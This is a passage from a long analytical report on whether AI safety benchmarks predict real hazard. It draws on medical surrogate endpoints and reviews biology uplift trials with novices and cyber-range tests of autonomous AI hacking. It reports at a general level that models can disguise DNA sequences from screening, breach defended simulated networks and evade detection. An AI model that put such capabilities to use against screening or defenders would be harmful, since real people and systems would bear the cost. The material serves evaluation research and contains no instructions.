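4. Once researchers adjust for the surrogate, the treatment has no remaining effect on the true outcome.

The fourth check is the demanding one. Writing T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, it requires in simplified form that

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

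Once you know a patient's surrogate measurement, learning which treatment they received should add no information about the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to pass through the surrogate. The surrogate in CAST failed this test, because patients taking the drugs had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often.

Few surrogates could meet such a standard. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls it very high and probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited practical use. A small study can also pass the fourth check by chance, because almost any remaining effect will be statistically insignificant with so few patients.

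Even meeting the criteria doesn't prove that the surrogate causes the outcome. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* explains that the criteria ignore common causes. A badly damaged heart, for example, can cause both extra beats and sudden death, and suppressing the beats doesn't repair the damage. Common causes can lead to the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that is associated with better outcomes but makes the outcome worse. The paradox can also arise when a treatment does harm that bypasses the surrogate, or improves the surrogate mainly in people for whom it matters little.

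For AI, the individuals are models and the interventions are what developers do to them. Suppose a developer uses a technique that makes a model forget facts tested by WMDP, and its score falls by half. Across models, low WMDP scores go with low general capability, and less capable models are presumably less dangerous. But this model still reasons and uses a search engine as well as it did before. The technique lowered the score without changing general capability, which is the common cause here, as the damaged heart was. The hazard may have fallen a lot or hardly at all. The correlation across models can't show which, so somebody would have to test what people can do with the treated model.

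The results of Ren and colleagues show something close to the paradox. Making a model bigger tends to raise both its TruthfulQA score, which counts as a safety improvement, and its knowledge of biological weapons. A company that used TruthfulQA as its surrogate for safety would see steady progress while one of the gravest hazards grew.

Evidence about a surrogate comes from particular patients on particular drugs, and it may not apply to others. CAST studied only patients who had had heart attacks, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that the medical profession wrongly extended its findings to other heart conditions. Similarly, evidence that a benchmark tracks hazard in chat models may not hold for agents that run for hours with access to tools.

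### Why passing a test means less as models improve

Even a benchmark with a known, constant error rate becomes less safe to rely on as hazardous models become more common. Suppose, using invented and deliberately favorable figures, that a benchmark catches 90% of hazardous models and clears 80% of safe ones, and that evaluators use it on 1,000 models.

| Share of models that are hazardous | Hazardous models that pass | Safe models that pass | Share of passing models that are hazardous |
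|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 720 | 1.4% |
| 30% | 30 | 560 | 5.1% |
| 50% | 50 | 400 | 11% |

When one model in ten is hazardous, a pass is fairly reassuring. When half are hazardous, one in nine of the models that pass the same test is hazardous.

Hazardous models pass 10% of the time and safe ones 80%, so a pass divides the odds that a model is hazardous by eight. Starting odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 72, and starting odds of 1 to 1 become 1 to 8. For a pass to be as reassuring at the higher base rate as at the lower one, the test would have to catch about 98.9% of hazardous models while still passing 80% of safe ones.

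The effect is worse when a missed hazard is very harmful. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the 1% standard applies, and this test couldn't clear any model even in the first row of the table. It could do so only if fewer than about 7.5% of the models tested were hazardous.

Failing the test becomes stronger evidence of hazard as hazardous models become more common. At a base rate of 10%, only a third of the models that fail are hazardous, while at 50% about four-fifths are. A benchmark can therefore provide stronger grounds for restricting models that fail even as it provides weaker grounds for releasing models that pass. A developer who says that a test "worked well for the last generation" may be right, but should still expect a greater number of hazardous models to pass it in the next one.

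### Few models and almost no outcomes

Nobody can fill in such a table with real figures for AI. Estimating the catch rate requires a set of models already known to be hazardous, and the benchmark is needed because there is no easy way to identify them.

The samples of models are also small. If a test flagged all of ten known hazardous models, its true catch rate could still be as low as 74% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it catches at least 90% would take 29 hazardous models with no misses. Correlations are also imprecise in small samples. With 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.40, which Ren and colleagues use as the upper limit for "low", is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7.

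These calculations treat the models as independent, but developers release models in families that share training data and methods, and they often build new models on top of old ones. Thirty models in ten families of three, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, provide about as much information as twelve unrelated models. Desai and colleagues rightly allow for this by resampling whole families when they estimate their margins of error, but resampling can't add variety to their sample of 53 models from 31 families.

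Weir and Taylor note that medical statisticians quickly realised how much data it takes to evaluate a surrogate, and began pooling trials. CAST alone had 1,498 patients, and every death was an unambiguous outcome. There is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks. If such an attack did occur, investigators might struggle to show that the attacker would have failed without AI.

### Anchoring cheap tests with occasional trials

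SecureBio, which makes the Virology Capabilities Test, accepts most of these criticisms but still defends benchmarks. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks four kinds of evidence about whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. Theoretical arguments are the weakest, followed by benchmarks and other tests of the model alone. Trials that measure how much AI helps people in a real laboratory are stronger. Actual incidents or near misses would be the strongest evidence, but nobody should wait for them.

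The case for benchmarks is largely that they cost less than trials. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and running it on another model costs a fraction of that. A trial with enough participants to give a clear answer costs millions. Researchers might manage one a year, by which time developers have released new models. Rejecting benchmarks outright therefore means relying on evidence that the field can't produce as fast as it needs. SecureBio compares benchmarks to the laboratory experiments on cells that drug companies run after theorising about a drug and before trying it on patients.

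SecureBio builds such tests and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is good, within limits. SecureBio also admits that the link between benchmark performance and potential harm is "poorly understood". It doesn't help that a benchmark is inexpensive to run if a company then treats the score as grounds for release.

SecureBio proposes using occasional trials to calibrate the benchmarks. Researchers would record in detail how participants used the AI, find the points where it helped or misled them, and match those points to benchmark questions. If an old model failed to warn people about a common laboratory mistake and a new one gets the matching question right, the new one would probably have helped more. Benchmarks whose scores reliably correlated with trial results would become "correlates of uplift", and evaluators could run them on every new model.

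The name "correlate of uplift" is adapted from "correlate of protection", a term in vaccine research for an easily measured immune response, such as an antibody level, used to estimate whether a vaccine protects people. *Assessing correlates of protection in vaccine trials* evaluates such correlates with both Prentice's criteria and the method that compares effects across trials, so it's reasonable to ask how a correlate of uplift would do on the same tests.

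Prentice's fourth check can't fail when the surrogate is a benchmark score. Antibody levels vary among vaccinated people, so researchers can compare people who had the same vaccine but responded differently. A benchmark score, however, belongs to the model, so everyone in the AI group of a trial uses a model with the same score, and nobody in the control group does. The surrogate and the treatment are therefore the same variable, and adjusting for the score removes the treatment too.

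Researchers could partly fix this by scoring the answers each participant received, which do vary. SecureBio's plan to study the records of use is a step in that direction. But skilled participants probably ask better questions, get better answers and would do better in the laboratory anyway. Skill would again be a common cause, making the answers look more useful than they were.

The alternative is to compare trials, treating each as one data point with a difference in benchmark score and a difference in uplift. CAST showed that this kind of evidence is essential, but it accumulates very slowly. A straight line fits any two points perfectly, so two trials can't show how wrong the next prediction might be. At one trial a year, with different participants and tasks each time, it would take many years to find out. A single trial with several groups, each using a different model, would give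 more points under the same conditions and might be a better use of the money.

Predictions can also fail beyond the models already tested. SecureBio notes that AI programming agents became popular suddenly, once they were good enough for many real jobs, though their benchmark scores had been rising predictably. If AI help in the laboratory follows the same pattern, a line fitted to weaker models will underestimate how much the first model good enough for real laboratory work can help.

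A reader commented on SecureBio's post that if a model gave people real uplift, a more capable successor presumably would too, and the question becomes whether its safeguards hold. So evidence of danger carries over to later models quite well, but evidence of safety, which a company needs to clear a new model based on an old trial, does not. Correlates of uplift could soon be good enough to choose which models to study and when to pay for another trial. Using them to clear models much stronger than any in the trials would require a kind of evidence that nobody is close to having.

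### Rating the benchmarks themselves

Calibrating a benchmark against trials works only if the benchmark stays trustworthy between trials. BenchRisk is an attempt to rate that trustworthiness. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) examined 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a decision, along with 196 precautions against them.

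Each way a benchmark can fail starts with a severity between 0 and 1 and a likelihood of 1, as if it were certain to happen. Each precaution reduces one or both by a set proportion, and the benchmark earns points equal to the fall in severity × likelihood. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like can tune their models to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. AILuminate, a safety benchmark for businesses, limits how often they can run it. McGregor and colleagues judge that this cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common sense, has no such limit and earns no points for this failure.

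They add up the points in five categories and convert each total to a scale from 0 to 100:

- comprehensiveness, whether the test covers what it claims to cover;
- intelligibility, whether users can understand the result;
- consistency, whether it gives stable answers;
- correctness, whether the answers are free of bias;
- longevity, whether it will stay reliable over time.

Most of the benchmarks did worst on longevity. BBQ, TruthfulQA and ETHICS all scored 0 there, mainly because academics publish their questions so that others can repeat the work, which also lets developers train on them. AILuminate had the best average, at 74, though BenchRisk discloses that some of its own authors helped to create it. The severity figures and the value of each precaution are expert guesses. When five BenchRisk authors independently rated BBQ, they were unanimous on 117 of the 196 precautions, which counts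 as moderate agreement. Future ratings will rely on what benchmark makers report about their own practices, without requiring proof.

The longevity scores also show that a benchmark's good qualities can conflict. For example, the American government's classified cyber benchmark would presumably score very well on longevity and badly on intelligibility.

A high BenchRisk score shows that a benchmark's makers took sensible precautions, but the calculation uses no data on outcomes, so the score can't show that the benchmark's results predict harm. In CAST, the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats but increased deaths, and even perfectly accurate heartbeat counts would not have prevented those deaths.

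## Do biology scores predict what people can do in a laboratory?

The most direct check of a safety score against an outcome comes from biology. Researchers gave AI models to people with little or no laboratory experience and measured what they could do, first on a computer and then in a laboratory. The laboratory tasks were safe substitutes for dangerous work, so they don't measure harm directly, but they come much closer to it than a written test does.

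### What the tests ask, and who relies on them

Each troubleshooting question in the Virology Capabilities Test lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the correct ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about 3% of the time, so the expert virologists' average of 22.1% is well above chance.

SecureBio makes three sister tests. One covers general methods in molecular biology, one covers the human pathogens that most worry biosecurity experts, and the third asks 96 open questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, 64.7% and 53.2% on them. It beat every expert on all three, apart from one who had answered only two of the open questions. (Experts often take only part of a test, so the comparison is rougher than it sounds.)

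Other tests measure whether a model can complete a task. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had models use software tools to design pieces of DNA that fit together, disguise a DNA sequence from screening software, and program a laboratory robot. Biologists who could also program had up to five hours for each task and averaged 33%, 22% and 20%, respectively. The models that attempted the tasks beat the median expert on all three. Some of the experts' mistakes were in the programming, so part of the gap has little to do with biology. The models did worst at disguising sequences, for which there is no published method. GPT-5.4 and two recent Claude models refused that task every time.

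Average scores don't show which questions models are improving on. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each test-taker. They found that many biology questions are no longer informative. Recent gains came mostly on the difficult questions, which in theory are most relevant to real risks.

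AI companies have relied heavily on such tests. Ho and Berg reviewed the practices of eight of them for the research organisation Epoch AI in June 2025. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations of biological risk, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert level on most of the public benchmarks. They could still improve on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Ho and Berg considered much more informative than the other common ones. WMDP often resembles a science quiz. ProtocolQA asks models to find errors that its makers inserted into published protocols, but a real attacker could look up the correct version.

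Ho and Berg could say much less about the companies' other evaluations because the published descriptions gave so little detail. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set the threshold for serious concern at five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%, but Anthropic had not published the maximum score. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they tested for biological risk.

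Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations were not strong evidence that models could help amateurs build a bioweapon. But the evaluations did make it plausible, so they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding its stricter protections. Answering the sceptics would probably take trials with people working in laboratories.

### Novices at a computer

The smallest step beyond testing a model alone is to test a person using it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. In one condition, participants could use several leading models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while in the other they had only the internet. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

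Novices with models were about 17% accurate, compared with 5% for novices without them, according to the commentary *Novice Uplift?*. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Since 17 is only 3.4 times 5, the 4.16 looks like an odds ratio, which compares the ratio of right to wrong answers in each group. The rounded percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.9. The effect is large on either measure, but the novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong.

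Four of the benchmarks had expert scores for comparison, and the novices using models beat the experts on three of them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, and the experts scored 22%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no help from AI.

The models often did better alone than novices did with them. The novices failed to use some of the models' knowledge, presumably because they asked the wrong questions or overruled good answers. A model's own score therefore overstates how well a novice will do with its help, even before any laboratory work begins.

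Safeguards made little difference, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dual-use relevance. The design has weaknesses, because participants knew which condition they were in and a few found the questions from two public benchmarks online. The bigger limitation is that the study measured success by another benchmark score, so a novice who copied the model's answer without understanding it would count as a success despite being no use in a laboratory.

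### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the only large laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They randomly assigned 77 to use models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

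The participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together model how someone could produce a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff set the goals and gave safety training, but did not explain how to do the tasks. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

The model group could use any of the leading systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including new ones as they came out. Hong and colleagues chose these systems for their high scores on biology benchmarks and ran them without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous exchanges. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The trial therefore tested how much capable models could help beginners who faced fewer obstacles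 than ordinary customers would.

Hong and colleagues' preregistered main outcome was finishing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people with models finished them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%), so the models didn't help by this measure.

The models appeared more helpful on finer measurements. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, on 21 of them, a larger share of the model group succeeded. Because nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, this is weaker evidence than the same result from 22 independent comparisons.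 It still suggests that models helped people get started and get further, even if few finished.

Between weeks two and eight, participants who had models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models grew more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

### What nine successes can exclude

The trial was too small to compare the groups reliably, because so few people succeeded. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would finish the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants finished, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead, by 7.8% to 6.6%.

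The data do exclude a very large effect. The model group did 1.4 percentage points worse, with a 95% interval from roughly 10 points worse to 7 points better. The forecasters had expected models to add 15 points, which is well outside that interval.

Hong and colleagues calculated that if models had doubled the odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. Finding "no significant difference" is therefore much weaker than showing that there is no effect. How much a doubling would matter depends on how many people try to do harm, which a trial with volunteers can't measure.

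Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, so that the results of each task informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered one, but it is probably the best single summary of the trial.

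Compounding that 1.4-fold improvement over three steps would overstate the benefit. It would make the whole sequence nearly three times as likely to succeed, but the same statistical model estimated only a 1.32-fold improvement for the core sequence, because the AI models did not help equally with every task.

### Two smaller laboratory studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a pilot study in which ten of its employees, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*). Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it.

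Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the two groups more alike. After a second attempt, four people in the model group had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the control group, although their own counts add up to two. They say the study was too small for statistical significance and its results are consistent with uplift. In its own summary, Los Alamos National Laboratory says more confidently that the findings show ways AI can uplift novices. OpenAI supplied the models.

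The observations are more useful than the counts. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later text version stopped doing this, but its long answers slowed people down. No written benchmark would have caught either problem. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that future studies should focus more on how uplift works, step by step, and less on statistical significance. That seems only partly right, because these details help explain a result, but a regulator also needs to know how large the effect is.

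In the second study, a robot did the laboratory work instead of a novice. Liu and colleagues tested whether success on the robot task in ABC-Bench carried over to a real machine. A person told OpenAI's o4-mini-high what was on the robot's deck, ran the program the model wrote, and passed back any error messages. The robot assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts.

This was better than the model's record in simulation, where it did not always check its own work, so the benchmark score understated what the system could do. But three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and the study had no control group. It also tested whether a model can direct a machine through a standard procedure, which is a different route to harm from coaching a beginner. If cheap robots take over more of the handling, a person's lack of manual skill will matter less,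 and trials that measure only coaching will not detect the change.

### Where the novices went wrong

Hong and colleagues' result seemed to support the view that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing. In the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the model group requested materials and, according to the trial's records, 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded, so it looked as if the models gave good instructions but the novices lacked the manual skill to carry them out.

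*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) is a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues redid the count based on what each person used in their last attempt.

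| Stage of the DNA assembly task, model group | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the hands-on stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a faulty plan, so nearly two-thirds of the failures began before manual skill could affect the outcome.

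Choosing the pieces was a purely computational problem, which models are supposed to be good at, but Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Most of the participants could not spot these errors, though an expert might have.

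The 41% is an upper limit, because people who worked out the right plan were probably more careful or able than the rest, who might have failed in the lab even with a perfect plan. The recount also covers only one task in one group, so it doesn't show that the models gave any advantage over the internet.

Hong and colleagues chose the models in their trial partly for their scores on questions about assembling DNA, yet the models often failed to help novices with that subject. This gap between score and outcome appeared while novices were consulting the models, before any hands-on work. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the information needed to answer them, whereas a beginner may leave out an important detail or not realize that it matters. About 40% of the participants given access to models never uploaded a photograph, although several of the models could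 interpret images.

Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, the only task where enough people succeeded to test for a link with usage.

### Did the scores mislead, or did the result expire?

One interpretation is that high scores overstate the hazard, because a model that outscored most virologists added little to what beginners could achieve with a search engine and YouTube. Another is that the trial correctly measured the models of mid-2025 but has little bearing on later ones.

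Rodriguez and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They report that the models in the trial made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and coped much worse with badly written questions. They therefore expect that future trials could find greater uplift. SecureBio has an interest in concluding that models are becoming dangerous in the way its tests suggest. Still, the notebooks are strong evidence that bad plans were common, and better advice would probably make some difference.

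If all 60 people who requested materials had received a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been roughly 25 successes instead of 12, or about a third of the whole group. Correcting the planning errors might therefore at most double success in this one task, unless the newer models also helped with the handling or persuaded more people to start. That would be a substantial improvement, but most participants still wouldn't have completed the task, and those who did would still have had to produce the virus particles.

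Newer tests of models working without novices give some support to both sides. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on ABC-Bench's task of designing DNA pieces, which is similar to the one many participants failed. Models do worse at deciding what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave models the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision point, and graded their proposals against what the laboratory actually decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%.

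The models interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, though one-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge. A novice can't supply those hints. (The test comes from a company, Gamow Labs, each model attempted each task only once, and a sensible proposal that differed from the laboratory's choice would lose marks.)

Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. A report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, covered in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but it helps them less in the laboratory. OpenAI has built a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw data. Its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that tests based on published figures may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

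None of this replaces a trial, and there appears to be no published laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Until there is one, nobody can say how much of the null result still holds. Some of it probably doesn't, because particular models made the planning errors and newer models make fewer of them. Beginners' trouble asking good questions and the need to handle living cells will change more slowly.

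Even on the second reading, the benchmark is a poor measure of hazard. By early 2025, o3, one of the models in the trial, outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. GPT-5.5 outscored all of them a year later. If today's models do give novices large uplift, the hazard rose a great deal while the comparison with experts barely changed. If they don't, the comparison was misleading from the start. A score above expert level is a good reason to pay for a trial, but it doesn't reliably predict the result.

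A member of the trial team, writing for METR (2026), points out that companies could once help to rule out risk by showing that their models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies can no longer make that argument. The trial's null result can't rule out risk from these stronger models either.

Like SecureBio, the METR author wants to calibrate benchmarks against laboratory trials, and proposes running the trials about every six months. Money is less of an obstacle than time and staff. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, the set of tests that includes ProtocolQA. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. But four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, and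 developers released four new frontier models during its eight weeks in the laboratory.

The next trial will also need to be more sensitive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% in the share of people who finish all the core tasks, it would need roughly 320 participants in each group, four times as many as Active Site had. Using easier tasks, or counting the steps each person completes, would require fewer people but give less evidence about whether they can complete the whole sequence. A trial of only beginners would leave out teams of experts, who may be better able to spot a model's mistakes. According to the METR post, studies of experts would probably be substantially harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

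Half-yearly trials also rely on the developer being able to tighten safeguards if a trial shows unexpected uplift. The developer can do this when people reach the model only through its own service. If it has published the weights, anyone who wanted the model will already have downloaded it by the time the results arrive.

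## Do hacking and software scores predict what happens on real systems?

A hacking test can resemble a real attack much more closely than a biology test can. Evaluators can let a model attack a copy of a company's network, but they can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus. The model also does the whole job on a computer, so the result doesn't depend on a novice's lab skills or ability to ask it good questions.

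These tests still vary a lot in realism. Isolated puzzles test one skill at a time. Simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a long attack. Real systems may also have people and software trying to stop the attack.

| | Isolated puzzles | Simulated networks | Real, defended systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Retrieve one hidden piece of text | Reach a fixed objective through many steps | Often unclear, since the attacker must find out what is worth taking |
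| Way in | Planted | Usually planted | There may be none |
| Defenders | None | Usually none | Monitoring software, and sometimes a security team |
| Cost of a mistake | None | Usually none | Lost access, a repaired flaw, perhaps arrest |

### From puzzles to networks

Most of the puzzles are "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must exploit a weakness in a program or website to retrieve a hidden string of text. Cybench is a widely used collection of them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models solve more than 80% of Cybench, and that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Some risk modellers have asked experts to convert Cybench results into an attacker's chance of success, but the puzzles omit much of what an attacker has to do. Anyone attempting a puzzle knows that there is a weakness to find, and doesn't have to avoid detection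 while looking for it.

Real intrusions often take dozens of steps across several machines. Britain's AISI built a test range called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16, or half the attack, even though it solved nearly all of Cybench.

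Part of the gap arises because the chance of failure compounds over many steps. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model that succeeded 90% of the time at each step would finish all 32 only 3% of the time (0.9^32). Finishing in 30% of attempts would require 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing in 60% would require 98.4%. Real agents can go back and retry, so their steps aren't independent, but a small gain in reliability that hardly shows in a puzzle score can probably still double the rate of complete attacks.

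AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested by May, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a rise at least this large over the earlier version's score nearly one time in five. The other range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence of improvement. It simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the newer version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier one had got stuck in the ordinary office systems. Both versions had the same name, so a score can go out of date even when the developer hasn't listed a new model.

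In April, AISI concluded from these results that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access. AISI could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system, because the ranges had no active defenders, little defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. In May, AISI repeated that the evidence did not show how these capabilities would carry over to "defended, real-world systems".

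### Networks with defences

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive research. It has separate networks for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software on its machines that blocks suspicious activity. To succeed, a model had to recover a scrambled form of an administrator's password. The designers didn't plant a way in, so the model had to find weaknesses that AISI didn't know about.

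AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* puts the counts at 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs cost a median of $168. AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

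Some features of the test made it easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in the router's settings let the models connect as if they were already inside the network, though they had no passwords. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords because it didn't work well in the simulation. The range had no security staff or AI to respond to an intrusion, and OpenAI's safeguards were off.

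GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can beat this network. The runs provide much less evidence about other networks, because they all used the same one. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks by themselves, given the security practices his agency commonly sees. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also noted Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks.

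The best evidence on the effect of an active defender is the experiment by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who ran the same attacks with and without AI defenders. The attacker was Opus 4.6, and each session on these two networks lasted an hour.

| Defence | Flags captured, 6-machine network | Flags captured, 30-machine network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on a single machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
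| Defenders covering every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

A single defender barely helped on the larger network, because the attacker could use the same flaw on neighboring machines. Defending every machine stopped the attack completely, but on the larger network the defenders did this by blocking connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A real company that did the same would have shut down its own business. The range had no customers, so the defenders faced no penalty for the outage.

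On a more realistic company network from a commercial supplier, the results were less tidy. With Opus 4.6 defending, the attacker compromised 45% fewer machines and took about three times as long. A smaller model noticed the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did, but it failed to change the compromised passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender at all. So noticing an attack is a poor measure of stopping one. (Both defenders had a 30-minute head start and the administrators' passwords, and some of the researchers work for the company that supplied the range.)

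Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that cyber ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult because the defenders improve along with the attackers. That would help keep the test informative, but the score would then measure the attacker's skill relative to the defender's. It could stay level while the attacker's skill doubled, as long as the defender's skill doubled too. A regulator worried about a hospital with old software and no AI defender would still need the attacker's score against a fixed opponent.

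### Real software and live systems

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both on isolated tasks and on real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on isolated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. On 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf products in which Irregular had planted no flaws, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra solved 86.

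The newer model was slightly better on the isolated tasks, but it succeeded two and a half times as often on real products. On Zero Energy, the older model never succeeded and the newer one always did. A rule that relied on the isolated-task scores would have badly underestimated the change.

On real products, GPT-6 Astra solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The model did run its own code through a flaw in a common browser, but only in a configuration that switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. Scores for evading detection rose only from 51% for the older model to 52% for the newer one. Attackers need that skill most when defenders are monitoring the system, so these models may have improved less against well-defended organisations than their other scores suggest.

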